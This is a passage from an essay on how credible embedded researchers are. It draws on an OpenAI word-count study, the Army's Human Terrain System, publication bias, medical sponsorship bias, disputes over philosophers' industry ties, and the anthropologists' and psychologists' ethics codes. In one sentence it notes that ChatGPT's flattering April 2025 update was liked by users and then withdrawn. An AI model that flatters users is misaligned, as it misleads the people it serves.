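In 2024, OpenAI wrote about safety roughly a hundred times as often as it wrote about ethics. "Ethics" or a related word appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles, and only once in 11 of those. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer whose previous title at Uber included the word. OpenAI labeled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 of them mentioned ethics in the text.

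Wilfley and colleagues conclude that their results show significant ethics washing. They argue that a vocabulary of safety and alignment gives authority to engineers and compliance staff, and pushes aside questions of justice and the people who would raise them. That could well be happening, but their evidence does not establish it, because they counted words without comparing them with OpenAI's actions. OpenAI also almost never uses the word "ethics", which makes it an odd example of a company advertising its ethics. The charge has to be that it now advertises its safety instead, and much of what it calls safety, such as protecting children, is an ethical matter.

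Word counts can mislead in other ways. The researchers noticed that "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 mostly because engineers use it for the rule by which a program chooses its next action. They also found that "safety" in 2019 often referred to Safety Gym, a piece of training software. The study covers one company, in English, and has no rival for comparison, so it cannot show whether OpenAI is unusual.

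About 17 percent of the OpenAI research publications in the study mentioned ethics, compared with 4 percent of the website articles. Papers are usually much longer than web posts, which may explain part of the gap. But of the three publications that mentioned ethics most, OpenAI wrote two with outside partners. The third argued that AI safety needs social scientists, and one of its authors was the philosopher Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI. The word seems to have turned up most when outsiders or a philosopher helped write the text.

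Wilfley and colleagues recommend that later studies compare a company's statements with its technical practice. A researcher could list every dated promise on OpenAI's website, identify those that later became expensive to keep, and check what the company did about each one. If a lab kept its expensive promises, critics would have no grounds to accuse it of ethics washing, even if its website never mentioned ethics.

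## Credibility to outsiders

An embedded researcher can be right even when outsiders have no good reason to believe her. Suppose a lab ethicist correctly reports that a chatbot does not make lonely people lonelier. Her credibility, meaning how much reason outsiders have to believe her report, depends on what they can check and whether they would have heard about a worse result. HTS had this problem after 2010, when, by Green's account, it improved but became more closed to the press.

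People can also believe a claim that nobody has tested, and the most famous claim about HTS is an example.

### The 60 to 70 percent claim

Colonel Martin Schweitzer commanded the brigade that received the first Human Terrain Team. He testified before two House subcommittees on April 24, 2008, ten days after returning from a 15-month deployment in eastern Afghanistan. In his written testimony, *Statement of Colonel Martin P. Schweitzer* (2008), he said that using the team had reduced his brigade's "kinetic operations", which involve force, by 60 to 70 percent. He added that without the team's advice, "we would have lost double the lives."

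Schweitzer had already given The New York Times a figure of 60 percent in October 2007, and Sims writes that this early praise led to the program's rapid expansion. The journalist Vanessa Gezari also writes in Newsweek that his support helped. By that autumn the Defense Department had authorized $40 million for more teams.

It is unclear what the percentage compares. Schweitzer said the team had reduced the operations "that otherwise would have occurred", so he may have been estimating how many more he would have ordered without it. Nobody can check that, because an army keeps no record of raids it didn't make. He may instead have meant that the number fell from one period to another, but he gave no totals. A fall could also simply mean that the brigade's commander had chosen to make fewer raids. He said enemy attacks and ordinary crime had also declined, but gave no figures for either.

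His other famous number was the count of districts that supported the Afghan government. He testified that 19 of the 86 districts in the brigade's area did when it took over in early 2007, and that 72 did by April 2008. The Washington Examiner's *A Counterinsurgency Grows in Khost*, a magazine article from the same spring, gives a starting figure of 22 and a count of 58 by the end of 2007. The difference in starting figures is small, but both counts came from the brigade's side, and neither source explains how anyone judged that a district supported the government.

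Schweitzer claimed less about the districts than about the raids, attributing "some of that change" to the team. According to the magazine article, much else happened in those months. Afghan security forces in the brigade's six provinces grew from 3,400 to 12,450. In Khost, the Americans put small groups of paratroopers in outposts beside the district offices. The Army had also finished or nearly finished 75 miles of paved road there, compared with 15 miles in the previous five years. When the magazine asked Schweitzer why Khost had become the most stable of his provinces, he credited its governor and ten of the twelve officials who ran its districts.

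His best story has the same problem. In Ghazni province, the brigade had been courting village elders, and the team pointed out that the mullahs had the real power. After officers began meeting the mullahs, 28 days passed without a shot, and the brigade captured 80 Afghan Taliban and 32 foreign fighters. The advice may well have been excellent, but capturing 112 fighters would reduce attacks with or without it. According to Sims, the team's interviews that summer also helped officers plan a military offensive in the same province.

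A comparison group would have helped separate the team's effect from other causes. Suppose a brigade with a team went from 100 operations a month to 35, while a similar brigade without one went from 100 to 50. The first brigade would probably have dropped to 50 without its team, so the team could take credit for about 15 of the 65 fewer operations. The Army was well placed to make this comparison because it wanted 26 teams and could not train them all at once. It could have drawn lots to decide which brigades received theirs first.

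The gains in Khost may not have lasted either. Bebber (2020), in *The Role of Provincial Reconstruction Teams (PRTs) in Counterinsurgency Operations*, says security there kept deteriorating in 2008 and "hype and publicity" could not hide it. He notes that within a couple of months Ann Marlowe, who had written the admiring magazine article, was revising her explanation to give more weight to the commanders' personalities. Violence was rising across Afghanistan, so the decline doesn't prove the team had accomplished nothing, but it does make the counts of friendly districts look less reliable.

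AI labs also publish impressive percentages about themselves. OpenAI, for example, reported a 65 to 80 percent fall in unsatisfactory answers to people in distress. This claim is much better than Schweitzer's because a company can give the old and new models the same conversations and compare their answers. Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's choice of conversations and its definition of a satisfactory answer.

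### What commanders could judge

Small Wars Journal's *HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System* (2009) reprints an order from the House Armed Services Committee for an independent assessment. In the order, the committee described the evidence of the program's benefits as anecdotal. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works mainly for the Navy, carried out the assessment. Faculty at West Point had already studied the teams, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, and the National Defense University did so later.

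All four relied heavily on interviews with commanders about what the teams had contributed to the mission. Most of the commanders led brigades, though some led smaller units or larger task forces.

| Study | Commanders interviewed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| West Point, 2008 | Commanders in Iraq, including some who had no team | Written for the Army command that ran HTS, and never published |
| Center for Naval Analyses, 2010 | Commanders who had worked with teams | Little time, and minimal cooperation from that command |
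| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2011–2012 | 19, the largest group | Combined teams from different countries |
| National Defense University, 2013 | 9, plus interviews from the earlier studies | No cooperation from that command, and covered only the early teams in Afghanistan |

In every study, most commanders valued their teams. Price cites four studies with positive results, but the last one reused interviews from the others, so they are not four independent confirmations. The West Point study had the best design because its interviewers could ask commanders without teams how they managed. Still, it compared only the two groups' opinions, not what happened in their districts.

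A commander is well placed to judge whether a team answered his questions, got along with his staff and saved him time. One officer in Khost said the team saved him 10 to 20 hours per village by telling him whom to talk to.

He needed the team because he didn't know the local population, so he is in a poor position to judge whether its account of them was correct. Gezari visited a different team, in Kandahar province, in 2009. Soldiers described its members to her as "cultural experts". One of them, a former Marine whose manner with farmers she admired, had not heard of the Hazaras, one of Afghanistan's main ethnic groups. (A year later he wrote to say he had since learned.) Another member, who spoke some Pashto, told her that people kept calling him an expert even after he said he wasn't one. He said he lived on an American base and visited Afghanistan for half a day at a time.

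Others had similar doubts. Sims and Michael Davies, who helped write the National Defense University study, report that team members judged their teams more harshly than commanders did. Members may have been disappointed idealists or had quarrels to settle with each other. But they also knew how they had produced the reports, which commanders saw only in finished form.

Commanders had other reasons to praise the teams. Robert Gates and David Petraeus supported the program, and Sims thinks this inevitably made senior officers' answers partly political. Commanders who praised their teams were also praising their own use of them. HTS paid for the teams from its own budget, so commanders never had to choose between a team and something else they wanted. This weakens Price's argument that commanders' steady support for such an expensive program suggests it filled a real gap.

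Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer, argued in the U.S. Army's *All our eggs in a broken basket* that HTS was draining the military's attention and money from a better option, long-term training that would help soldiers understand foreign cultures for themselves. Asking commanders whether they liked their HTS teams does not show whether better-trained soldiers would have done more.

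Davies (2013) defended the program in *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams*, a reply to Gian Gentile, an Army colonel who had called the teams ineffective. Davies pointed to the commanders' ratings, but his examples are more persuasive. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with them. Another found that the Army's purchases for a base were raising local prices so sharply that people thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. In both cases the command changed its procedures. An outsider could check such stories against prices and orders, but would find it much harder to check a commander's general satisfaction.

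Davies acknowledges that some members were grossly unqualified, that some leaders were poisonous, and that one commander compared using a team to gather basic facts about villages to fighting a forest fire with a squirt gun. In *Institutional Failure* (Davies, 2016), he accuses a *USA Today* reporter of calling the teams worthless on the word of one brigade commander, even though the reporter had a study in which most commanders disagreed. That criticism is fair. Davies also considers it selective that the reporter quoted the study's statement that the teams "collectively were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort". But the study's two findings are compatible, because a team can help its own commander without the teams together doing much to change the course of the war.

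Davies was defending his own research, but he concedes that commanders' opinions alone are a limited measure, and he asked Congress to fund long-term studies in each country. Those studies would have needed the Army's cooperation, but according to a passage Sims quotes from Davies's study, the Training and Doctrine Command routinely turned down outside researchers who wanted to study the program. If the teams were as good as commanders said, those researchers were the people most able to prove it.

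An AI company is in a similar position when it cites satisfied users. The people who tried ChatGPT's flattering update in April 2025 seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it.

### Five studies and one publication

A company can mislead people with an error-free study if it doesn't disclose the other studies it ran.

Suppose an outsider thinks a chatbot is as likely to be safe as not, so her starting probability that it is safe is 0.5. The lab studies the question. If the chatbot is safe, the study comes out favorable with probability 0.8. If it isn't, the study comes out favorable by bad luck with probability 0.2. The lab has promised to publish the result whatever it is, and the result is favorable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chatbot is safe is now:

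(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

Now suppose the lab runs five independent studies and publishes one favorable result if it gets any. The outsider reads the same paper, but what she has really learned is that at least one study in five was favorable. For a safe chatbot, that is nearly certain: 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997. For an unsafe one it is still likely: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.6723. So the probability becomes:

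(0.5 × 0.9997) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9997 + 0.5 × 0.6723) = 0.60

The paper is just as accurate as before, but it is much weaker evidence. With twenty unpublished studies, it would raise the outsider's estimate only from 0.50 to about 0.503. Publication review can produce the same selective pattern without anyone at the lab intending it, if a favorable paper is approved in a week and an awkward one needs another round of comments.

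The practice also hurts honest companies. Suppose she thinks a lab is equally likely to have run one study that it would have published regardless of the result, or to have run five and picked one. A favorable paper then raises her estimate to about 0.67. A lab that ran a single study and reported it faithfully deserved 0.80, but it gets the lower estimate because other labs might be choosing their results.

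Preregistration would fix much of this. Before collecting any data, researchers deposit a public, dated record of which studies they will run, what they will measure and how they will analyze it. If they also commit to reporting every result, the outsider can use all five:

| Favorable studies out of five | Probability that the chatbot is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
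| 4 | 0.985 |
| 5 | 0.999 |

If only one of the five studies was favorable, the chatbot is almost certainly unsafe, but if the lab published only that study, she would put the probability that the chatbot is safe at 0.60. Registration is useful even if a lab breaks its promise to report, because she can see that four studies are missing and ask why.

Real studies are rarely independent. Five tests that share a flaw will tend to agree, so the lab gets fewer chances at a lucky result than it would from independent tests, and five honest successes are also weaker evidence. A drug trial takes years, but a lab can run a hundred automated tests on a model in a morning and register only the ones it already expects to go well. To prevent this, an outside body would have to log the tests as they ran, or at least run some of its own.

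Registration doesn't fix a badly chosen study either. If the lab picks an easy test that an unsafe chatbot passes half the time, one favorable result raises the probability that the chatbot is safe to only 0.62, even if the lab registered the test and published everything.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of both problems. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues reviewed 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, the companies left 22 unpublished, and 11 appeared in a form that made the results look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the agency's figure was 51 percent. Turner's team could discover this only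 because the companies had to register each trial with the government beforehand.

A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies funded by manufacturers with those funded by others. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion.

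The reviewers did not find that company studies were generally worse by the usual standards. Company studies randomized patients about as well as other studies did, and were better at concealing from patients and doctors who got which treatment. A careful reader of the methods would therefore often miss whatever made the results more favorable, such as a weak rival treatment or an unpublished trial. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies might also pay to test the products they have most reason to expect will work.

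The 1.27 figure may not apply to an AI lab's own research. It concerns whether treatments work, while lab ethicists mostly study harm, and the Cochrane estimate for harms was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. Many of the sponsored studies in the review were also by university researchers, who depend less on the company than its own staff do. The drug industry has trial registries and a regulator that sees unpublished results, while most AI research has neither. These last two differences suggest that the effect could be larger at a lab, though nobody has measured it. The direction of the effect is more likely to apply to a lab than its size, because a lab, like a drug company, can choose which tests to run and which results to publish.

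Readers can also overcorrect. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's quality and stated funder. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether or not the trials were rigorous. Someone who discounts everything a lab publishes by the same amount will reject good research and give the lab less reason to do rigorous work.

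### The dispute over philosophers' industry ties

Leading medical journals have long required authors to declare who pays them, but philosophy journals mostly have not, partly because companies had no interest in paying philosophers for most of the field's history. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor told *Science* that ties between philosophy and industry have multiplied in the past five years (quoted in UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026).

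That summer she and Craig Callender circulated an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of conflicts of interest. The letter, reprinted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), says that ties are now especially common with companies that make AI products. About 170 people had signed it by the time O'Connor and Callender (2026) explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*.

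Both have studied how industries influence science, and they worry less about bribery than about which research companies choose to fund. A soda company can pay for sound research on exercise so that people hear more about exercise and less about soda. Similarly, a technology company could support scholars who study how users spread misinformation but not those who study the platforms. Each paper may be accurate and each author sincere, but the company has still changed what the field talks about.

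The philosopher Victor Kumar replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* that the conflict exists but is not significant. He doesn't object to disclosure, and he accepts that a reader can check a philosopher's argument on the page but can't see which questions the author avoided or which strong objection got only two sentences. He also says he is enthusiastic about AI, has taken no money from the industry, and wrote the essay with support from a grant partly funded by the Templeton Foundation.

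Kumar argues that other pressures are stronger and push the opposite way. He says that most philosophical work on AI is critical, that critical papers are easier to publish, and that grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs more research. Academics also have personal reasons to resent a technology that writes their students' essays and threatens their status. He borrows the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison of asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar argues that a few industry-funded enthusiasts keep this imbalance from getting worse. He thinks the letter's argument applies better to the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities and has made social justice a priority in all its grants.

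Callender replied to him in the comments that public and nonprofit sources had funded most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' strategy still worked. A handful of scientists likewise did much to spread doubt about climate change, because politicians and journalists used their work far beyond the universities.

Callender's argument is stronger than Kumar's. Opposite biases may roughly cancel for someone who reads the whole literature, but a senator's aide reads one paper or hears one witness, and a company can help choose which. However, Callender's examples assume that the product is dangerous, which was clear for cigarettes, while philosophers of AI disagree about whether AI is. Kumar is also right that a career can depend on a conclusion as much as a grant can. Neither measured how much industry money changes philosophers' conclusions. Someone could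 do so by collecting papers the same philosophers wrote before and after taking the money, removing the names and dates, and asking readers to judge how favorable each paper is to the industry.

Kumar worries more about what comes after disclosure. He asks why signers who really believe AI companies resemble tobacco companies would stop at a footnote. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company and supports disclosure, asked Callender nearly the same question. Callender said the letter sought only transparency. He thinks cutting ties is justified in special cases like tobacco, and he mentioned milder measures, such as the extra review the University of California requires before its researchers can accept tobacco money.

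Another question was how much to declare. Kumar says the letter would cover close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies and apply to papers already in print, and he thinks both go too far. Patrick Lin, another philosopher with industry ties, signed the letter but asked whether he would have to list every conference that had ever paid his airfare. Callender pointed out that paid trips were among the drug industry's most notorious gifts to doctors.

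Disclosure would change little for full-time lab ethicists, since their papers usually name their employer already. It matters more for part-time consultants who publish under a university's name, such as the philosophers who write reports on how well a model reasons about moral dilemmas. Disclosure is also a modest remedy, because in the example of the five studies, a note saying "funded by the lab" gives the reader a reason to worry but doesn't reveal whether there were four other studies. For research with data, registration can reveal this. Philosophical arguments have no equivalent, so readers have to look for the objection that the author left out. Journals could help by sending industry-funded papers to a referee who is likely to think of it.

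### The cost to colleagues

Outsiders often can't tell which researchers worked for a program, so they may also distrust those who never joined it. In his 1919 letter about anthropologists who spied, Franz Boas complained that every country would now distrust foreign scholars who came to do honest work. After Project Camelot, other American researchers in Latin America faced similar suspicion.

Critics of HTS feared the same result. Villagers who saw anthropologists arrive with an army might take the next one for a spy, even if she came alone to study weddings. The anthropologist Roberto González repeated this warning when the program ended. Davies quotes it and objects that González offered no evidence. Davies is right that González described only a potential harm, but such harm is hard to document because villagers seldom explain why they turn a researcher away, and researchers who expect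 to be turned away study something else.

A case from Pakistan provides better evidence that distrust can spread to professionals who weren't involved. In 2011 the public learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccinators. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later compared districts before and after the revelation. Vaccination rates fell 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation increase in support for Islamist parties, roughly the difference between an average district and a fairly supportive one. Parents stopped trusting doctors and nurses who had nothing to do with the CIA. But the CIA operation depended on deception, while Human Terrain Teams arrived openly with soldiers, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about HTS.

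Colleagues can also punish each other. During training in Kansas in 2009, an anthropologist who had joined HTS asked Gezari not to identify him because he had many friends in the profession and did not want emails calling him "the scum of the earth". His reaction was understandable, but if some anthropologists hide their work for the military, outsiders have reason to wonder about all of them.

AI ethics could suffer the same damage. A university team that asks people to donate their chat logs may get fewer volunteers after a lab misuses some, even if the team has never taken a company's money. If a philosopher with no industry ties testifies that a product is safe, the committee may still assume somebody paid her to say so. Her statement that she is independent would be more credible if people with industry ties were required to disclose them. Disclosure would help a philosopher with a lab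 contract only if her colleagues read her argument before judging her.

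## Professional duties and protection for dissenters

A professional duty is one that a person's profession requires her to fulfill toward someone other than her employer. For example, a doctor who harms a patient on her hospital's orders can lose her license. This penalty also makes it easier for her to refuse, because any doctor the hospital hired instead would face it too.

An embedded researcher may have a professional duty with nobody to enforce it. Anthropologists have been in that position for most of the past century. Military psychologists could lose their licenses, but their association wrote rules that suited the Pentagon. Ethicists at AI labs have no shared code, so those who object to their company's conduct have to rely on contracts, employment law and each other.

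### Boas and the spies

In December 1919, Franz Boas published a letter accusing four anthropologists, whom he didn't name, of spying. They had done intelligence work in Central America. Ten days later, the governing council of the American Anthropological Association censured him. David Price's *Anthropologists as Spies*, published in The Nation, identifies the four. Three of them, Samuel Lothrop, Sylvanus Morley and Herbert Spinden, voted for the censure. The fourth, John Mason, did not, and later wrote Boas an apologetic letter.

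Boas was right about Lothrop, at least. Price obtained FBI records showing that Lothrop spied for the Navy in the First World War and for the FBI in the Second, when he watched trade and politics in Peru while pretending to do archaeology. Lothrop told headquarters that his cover was weakening and that somebody would eventually ask why an archaeologist "spends most of his time in towns asking questions".

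The council seems to have worried less about whether the charge was true than about what the publicity would do to fieldwork. In a 1951 letter reprinted in Price's *The Shameful Business* (2001), Leslie Spier, who attended the meeting as a young man, blamed the censure on old grudges against Boas, especially that of the head of the Smithsonian, and on the patriotism of a country that had just fought a war. He sided with Boas but concluded that the association should leave its members' outside conduct alone. Others think it should have condemned the spying. The American Anthropological Association's *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005) records the members' vote to rescind the censure, 63 years after Boas died.

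### Thailand and the 1971 code

The American Anthropological Association (AAA) returned to the subject after Project Camelot. In a 1967 statement, which appears in *Past AAA Statements on Ethics*, it declared that "constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science" and told members not to use research as a cover for intelligence work. But the statement dealt mainly with researchers' freedom and included little about their duties to the people they studied.

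In March 1970, antiwar students published documents stolen from an anthropologist's unlocked files. The students accused specialists on Thailand of gathering village information that the Thai and American governments could use against communist rebels. The specialists replied that none of their work was secret. They said they had stayed close to the agencies to make the programs less harmful, which is the usual argument for working inside such programs.

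Eric Wolf, who chaired the AAA's new ethics committee, and Joseph Jorgensen, another member, publicly condemned the specialists without first telling them of the charges. According to Hill's *The Committee on Ethics*, the board reprimanded both men and ordered the committee to stop collecting material on cases. A panel under Margaret Mead then reviewed 6,000 pages of documents. It thought secret intelligence work had very likely taken place in Thailand, but it cleared the association's civilian members and said some ethics committee members had behaved unethically. At the 1971 annual meeting, the association's members overwhelmingly rejected the panel's report as a whitewash.

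For the second time, the AAA had rebuked only the accusers. The board had a better case for this in 1970 than the council had in 1919, because people should learn of the charges against them before the public does. But the AAA had no procedure for hearing charges until 1973.

The American Anthropological Association adopted a stronger code in May 1971. The code put the people studied first, and it barred anthropologists from making secret agreements with sponsors or giving them reports that the public couldn't also read. An anthropologist on a Human Terrain Team could hardly have followed these rules, since the Army restricted access to almost all the teams' reports.

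But by then the rule against secrecy was gone. The 1990 code said only that anthropologists had no professional obligation to report to government officials unless they had agreed to do so in their terms of employment. Price dates the change largely to a 1984 revision, but the AAA's own text, as amended through November 1986, still contains the ban, so the association must have dropped it later. Under the new wording, an employment contract could require what the old code had told anthropologists to refuse.

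### An association without penalties

Hill writes that the ethics committee received three to six cases a year, most often about plagiarism and other quarrels between colleagues. It had no authority over nonmembers and few means of investigating, and it risked a lawsuit if it denounced someone. Hill knew of only one definite punishment of a member, the censure of Boas, who had reported the spying.

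In 1995 the American Anthropological Association (AAA) stopped judging complaints under its ethics code and began using the code only to educate people. The *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics* explains why. The commission said a working system would need to have fair procedures, meaningful penalties, and moral if not legal standing, take every appropriate case, and deliver what it promised. The AAA's system failed all these tests, and no case had ever reached a final hearing. The association didn't ask new members to accept the code.

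Some anthropologists approve of this. Writing as chair of the ethics committee, Black argues in *Ethics, Anthropology, and Adjudication* that judging a case oversimplifies it, because a researcher may be able to avoid harming one group only by risking harm to another. That is a good reason to judge carefully, but a panel can still hear a hard case and clear the accused.

In 2000 Price reported that Joe Watkins, an earlier chair, doubted the AAA would even investigate an anthropologist caught spying. Watkins hoped public awareness might keep such people in line, as the clowns in Pueblo communities do by ridiculing wrongdoers. Price replied that ridicule would hardly deter a spy who didn't fear the AAA's penalties.

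### The verdicts on HTS

The AAA could still express an opinion. On October 31, 2007, the American Anthropological Association (2007) published its board's statement on HTS, which gave five grounds for concern:

1. Disclosure: in a war zone, HTS anthropologists could not always distinguish themselves from soldiers or explain who they were.
2. Divided duties: what they owed their military unit could conflict with their obligation not to harm the people they studied.
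3. Consent: those people could not easily refuse to talk.
4. Targeting: commanders might use the information to choose whom to attack.
5. Danger to others: linking anthropology with the US military could endanger anthropologists who had nothing to do with HTS, and the people they studied.

The board wrote about risks and likely violations because nobody at the association had studied the program systematically. It expressed "disapproval" and called HTS an "unacceptable application of anthropological expertise".

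The AAA board's statement also described the Iraq War as widely recognized to be a denial of human rights. CNAS's *Anthro vs. the Army* (2007), a blog post from a Washington think tank, took this as evidence that opposition to the war had driven the statement. The critic had a point, since the AAA's own commission warned that month against judging military work by whether anthropologists approved of the war. The profession had served willingly against Hitler and condemned the same service in Vietnam. But the five grounds in the board's statement would apply equally to a popular war, and the board would have been more persuasive if it had left out Iraq's politics.

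In its November 2007 report, the commission declined to reject all military work because a blanket ban would have covered people whose jobs raised few of these problems. The American Anthropological Association's examples included an anthropologist who examines the bodies of apparent victims so that prosecutors can charge soldiers, and another who advises on protecting ancient sites during a war. But the commission was willing to reject a particular program. In October, it had sent the board two memos on HTS and drafted a resolution to "repudiate" it. It also suggested asking the military to sign an agreement not to call such work "anthropology".

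The AAA later asked the commission to study HTS itself, and the commission reported in December 2009. According to ArtsJournal's *Panel*, it found that the program had two conflicting goals, research and counterinsurgency. The commission objected that military missions determined the fieldwork, that no outsider reviewed it, and that the people interviewed were in a war and might feel coerced. It concluded that under those conditions the work could "no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology", as quoted by Time. *What happens when the U.S. military decides that an academic discipline's professional ethics code is a nuisance?* (2010) reports that all ten members agreed, including two military anthropologists and one from Sandia National Laboratories. Agreement from members with those backgrounds makes it hard to dismiss the verdict as hostility to the armed forces.

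The commission was judging the program's design, so its verdict applied even to team members who interviewed people considerately. Only part of its reasoning applies to AI labs. Their studies of users often lack outside review too, but involve no armed escort, so the verdict supports requiring outside review but not condemning the job.

### What the AAA could do to a member

The AAA could not stop a member from joining HTS, and Time reported that the association had no power to punish one who did. An HTS anthropologist told the Dallas Morning News that she wasn't worried about the military using her information to kill or capture an insurgent. Even if she belonged to the AAA, she risked only her colleagues' disapproval.

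According to the blog antropologi.info, the audience at one session of the 2007 annual meeting applauded a suggestion that the association expel anyone who worked with the military. A graduate student who defended such work was in tears at one point. The commission's report called it unacceptable to demonize colleagues because of their employer.

The association did control its newsletter and its code of ethics. The commission proposed that three board members vet potentially problematic military job advertisements. In 2009 the commission recommended emphasizing to job seekers that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, according to the website of the documentary *Human Terrain*. The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Opposes U.S. Military's Human Terrain System Project* reports that members at the 2007 meeting voted to restore the 1971 language on secrecy. The vote was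 only advisory, but the board drafted new rules. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists* (2008) reported that concern about HTS and similar programs prompted them. The full membership approved a revised code in early 2009.

Ben Wintersteen, who had a master's degree in anthropology and had just finished HTS training, told Time that the AAA's condemnation discouraged critical, ethical anthropologists from joining, and that soldiers and local people would suffer as a result. His class of about 50 had about 13 social scientists, five of them with doctorates. He was probably right that the AAA made good recruits scarcer, though HTS was also hiring too fast to be selective. The Army never measured whether better teams would have saved lives, so we don't know whether the shortage led to deaths.

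### The psychologists and the Pentagon

The American Psychological Association (APA) had more power than the AAA. It could expel members and affect whether they kept their licenses. Psychologists who treat patients need a state license, and many states base their standards on the APA's ethics code. In 2005 the APA used this authority in a way that helped the Pentagon.

By the time the American Psychological Association (APA) set up a task force on ethics and national security, the public knew about abuses at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo, and psychologists had advised interrogators. Six of the task force's nine voting members had ties to the military or intelligence agencies. They met for three days in June and concluded that psychologists could ethically assist interrogations and would help keep them safe, legal, ethical and effective. The APA's board adopted the guidelines within about a week,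 without waiting for a vote by its larger governing council.

In 2006 two physicians' groups, the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association, told their members not to take part directly in interrogations, and the Pentagon said it would prefer to use psychologists.

The APA's approach could look respectable to outsiders. In its 2007 report, the anthropologists' commission mentioned the APA's guidelines and noted that the APA encouraged psychologists to consult others about hard cases. The commission wrote that anthropologists might adopt a similar approach, though it added that the APA's had shortcomings.

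In 2014, after the journalist James Risen published evidence of close contacts between the APA and the government, the association hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate. In July 2015 he reported that APA officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the guidelines loose, so that they wouldn't restrict military psychologists any more than the Pentagon's own rules did. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, had worked on the wording behind the scenes with Morgan Banks, an Army psychologist on the task force. Hoffman thought the main motive was to please the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists. He didn't find that APA officials knew about the CIA's program of brutal interrogations, but he said they had avoided looking into likely abuse.

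Behnke lost his job. That August the APA's council voted, with one dissenting vote, to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Within months the military sharply cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo. The AAA's condemnation of HTS had less effect, probably because military psychologists, unlike HTS anthropologists, needed professional licenses.

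The people Hoffman criticized said he had ignored Pentagon rules that by 2005 already prohibited abuse, and that guidelines consistent with those rules would therefore have protected prisoners. In 2017 Behnke, another former APA official and three retired Army psychologists, including Banks, sued Hoffman, his law firm and the APA for defamation. An Ohio court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs sued again in Washington, where an argument over a law against suits that punish public debate delayed the case for years.

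If they are right about the Pentagon's rules, the guidelines did less damage than Hoffman suggested. The process would still be unacceptable, because the APA was supposed to tell psychologists when to refuse an employer's request, and it let people who worked for that employer help decide.

This is capture, in which an organization comes to serve the people it is supposed to restrain. Price's article in The Nation describes another case at the AAA in the early 1950s, a secret agreement under which CIA staff and computers produced a directory of the association's members, with their languages and areas of expertise, and the CIA kept a copy. Neither association needed a bribe, because the AAA wanted a directory and the APA wanted good relations with a major employer. An association of AI ethicists would probably want jobs for its younger members, money for conferences and access to unreleased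 models, all of which labs can supply.

Licensing boards did not reliably enforce psychologists' duties either. In 2010 the APA told the Texas board that James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogations, should lose his license if the allegations against him were true. The board dismissed the complaint the next year. The APA could not discipline Mitchell itself because he was no longer a member. The APA had authority over John Leso, a military psychologist accused of taking part in an abusive interrogation at Guantánamo, but it closed his case without charges after nearly seven years.

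### Would a code help lab ethicists?

Lab ethicists have no licensing body and no code that binds them all. Some belong to the Association for Computing Machinery, which tells its members to avoid harm and can expel those who violate its code, but a lab can hire people who have never joined. An ethicist who refuses an assignment can say only that she objects to it, and her employer can give it to someone who doesn't.

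A license would change this only if labs had to employ people who held one. Suppose a state required a licensed ethicist's signature before a company could sell a companion chatbot to children. Her refusal would then matter, because the company couldn't replace her with somebody unlicensed. But the state would have to decide what the licensing exam should test. That would be harder than for engineers, who mostly agree on how to tell whether a bridge will stand, because philosophers disagree about when a chatbot should overrule its user. The exam could easily reward one school of thought, or knowledge of a checklist. Labs also employ many of the people who best understand how models behave, so they would probably supply some of the examiners, just as the Pentagon supplied members of the psychologists' task force.

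A code that governs how lab ethicists behave would be easier to write than one that governs what they conclude, because philosophers who disagree on other questions could still accept it. It could require lab ethicists to put serious objections in writing, to disclose who pays them, and to correct the company if it claims to have followed advice that it rejected. It could also forbid them to sign away their right to criticize the company after they leave.

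The AAA's experience suggests how to enforce professional duties. Members should agree to the code when they join, and the association should promise to hear only the few kinds of complaint it can afford to investigate. Nobody who receives money from a lab should judge these complaints. Even then, expulsion would be a mild penalty. Writing the code into employment contracts would be more useful, because a lab that fired an ethicist for following the code would be breaking its own agreement, and a court could enforce the duty even if the profession couldn't.

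### OpenAI's exit agreements

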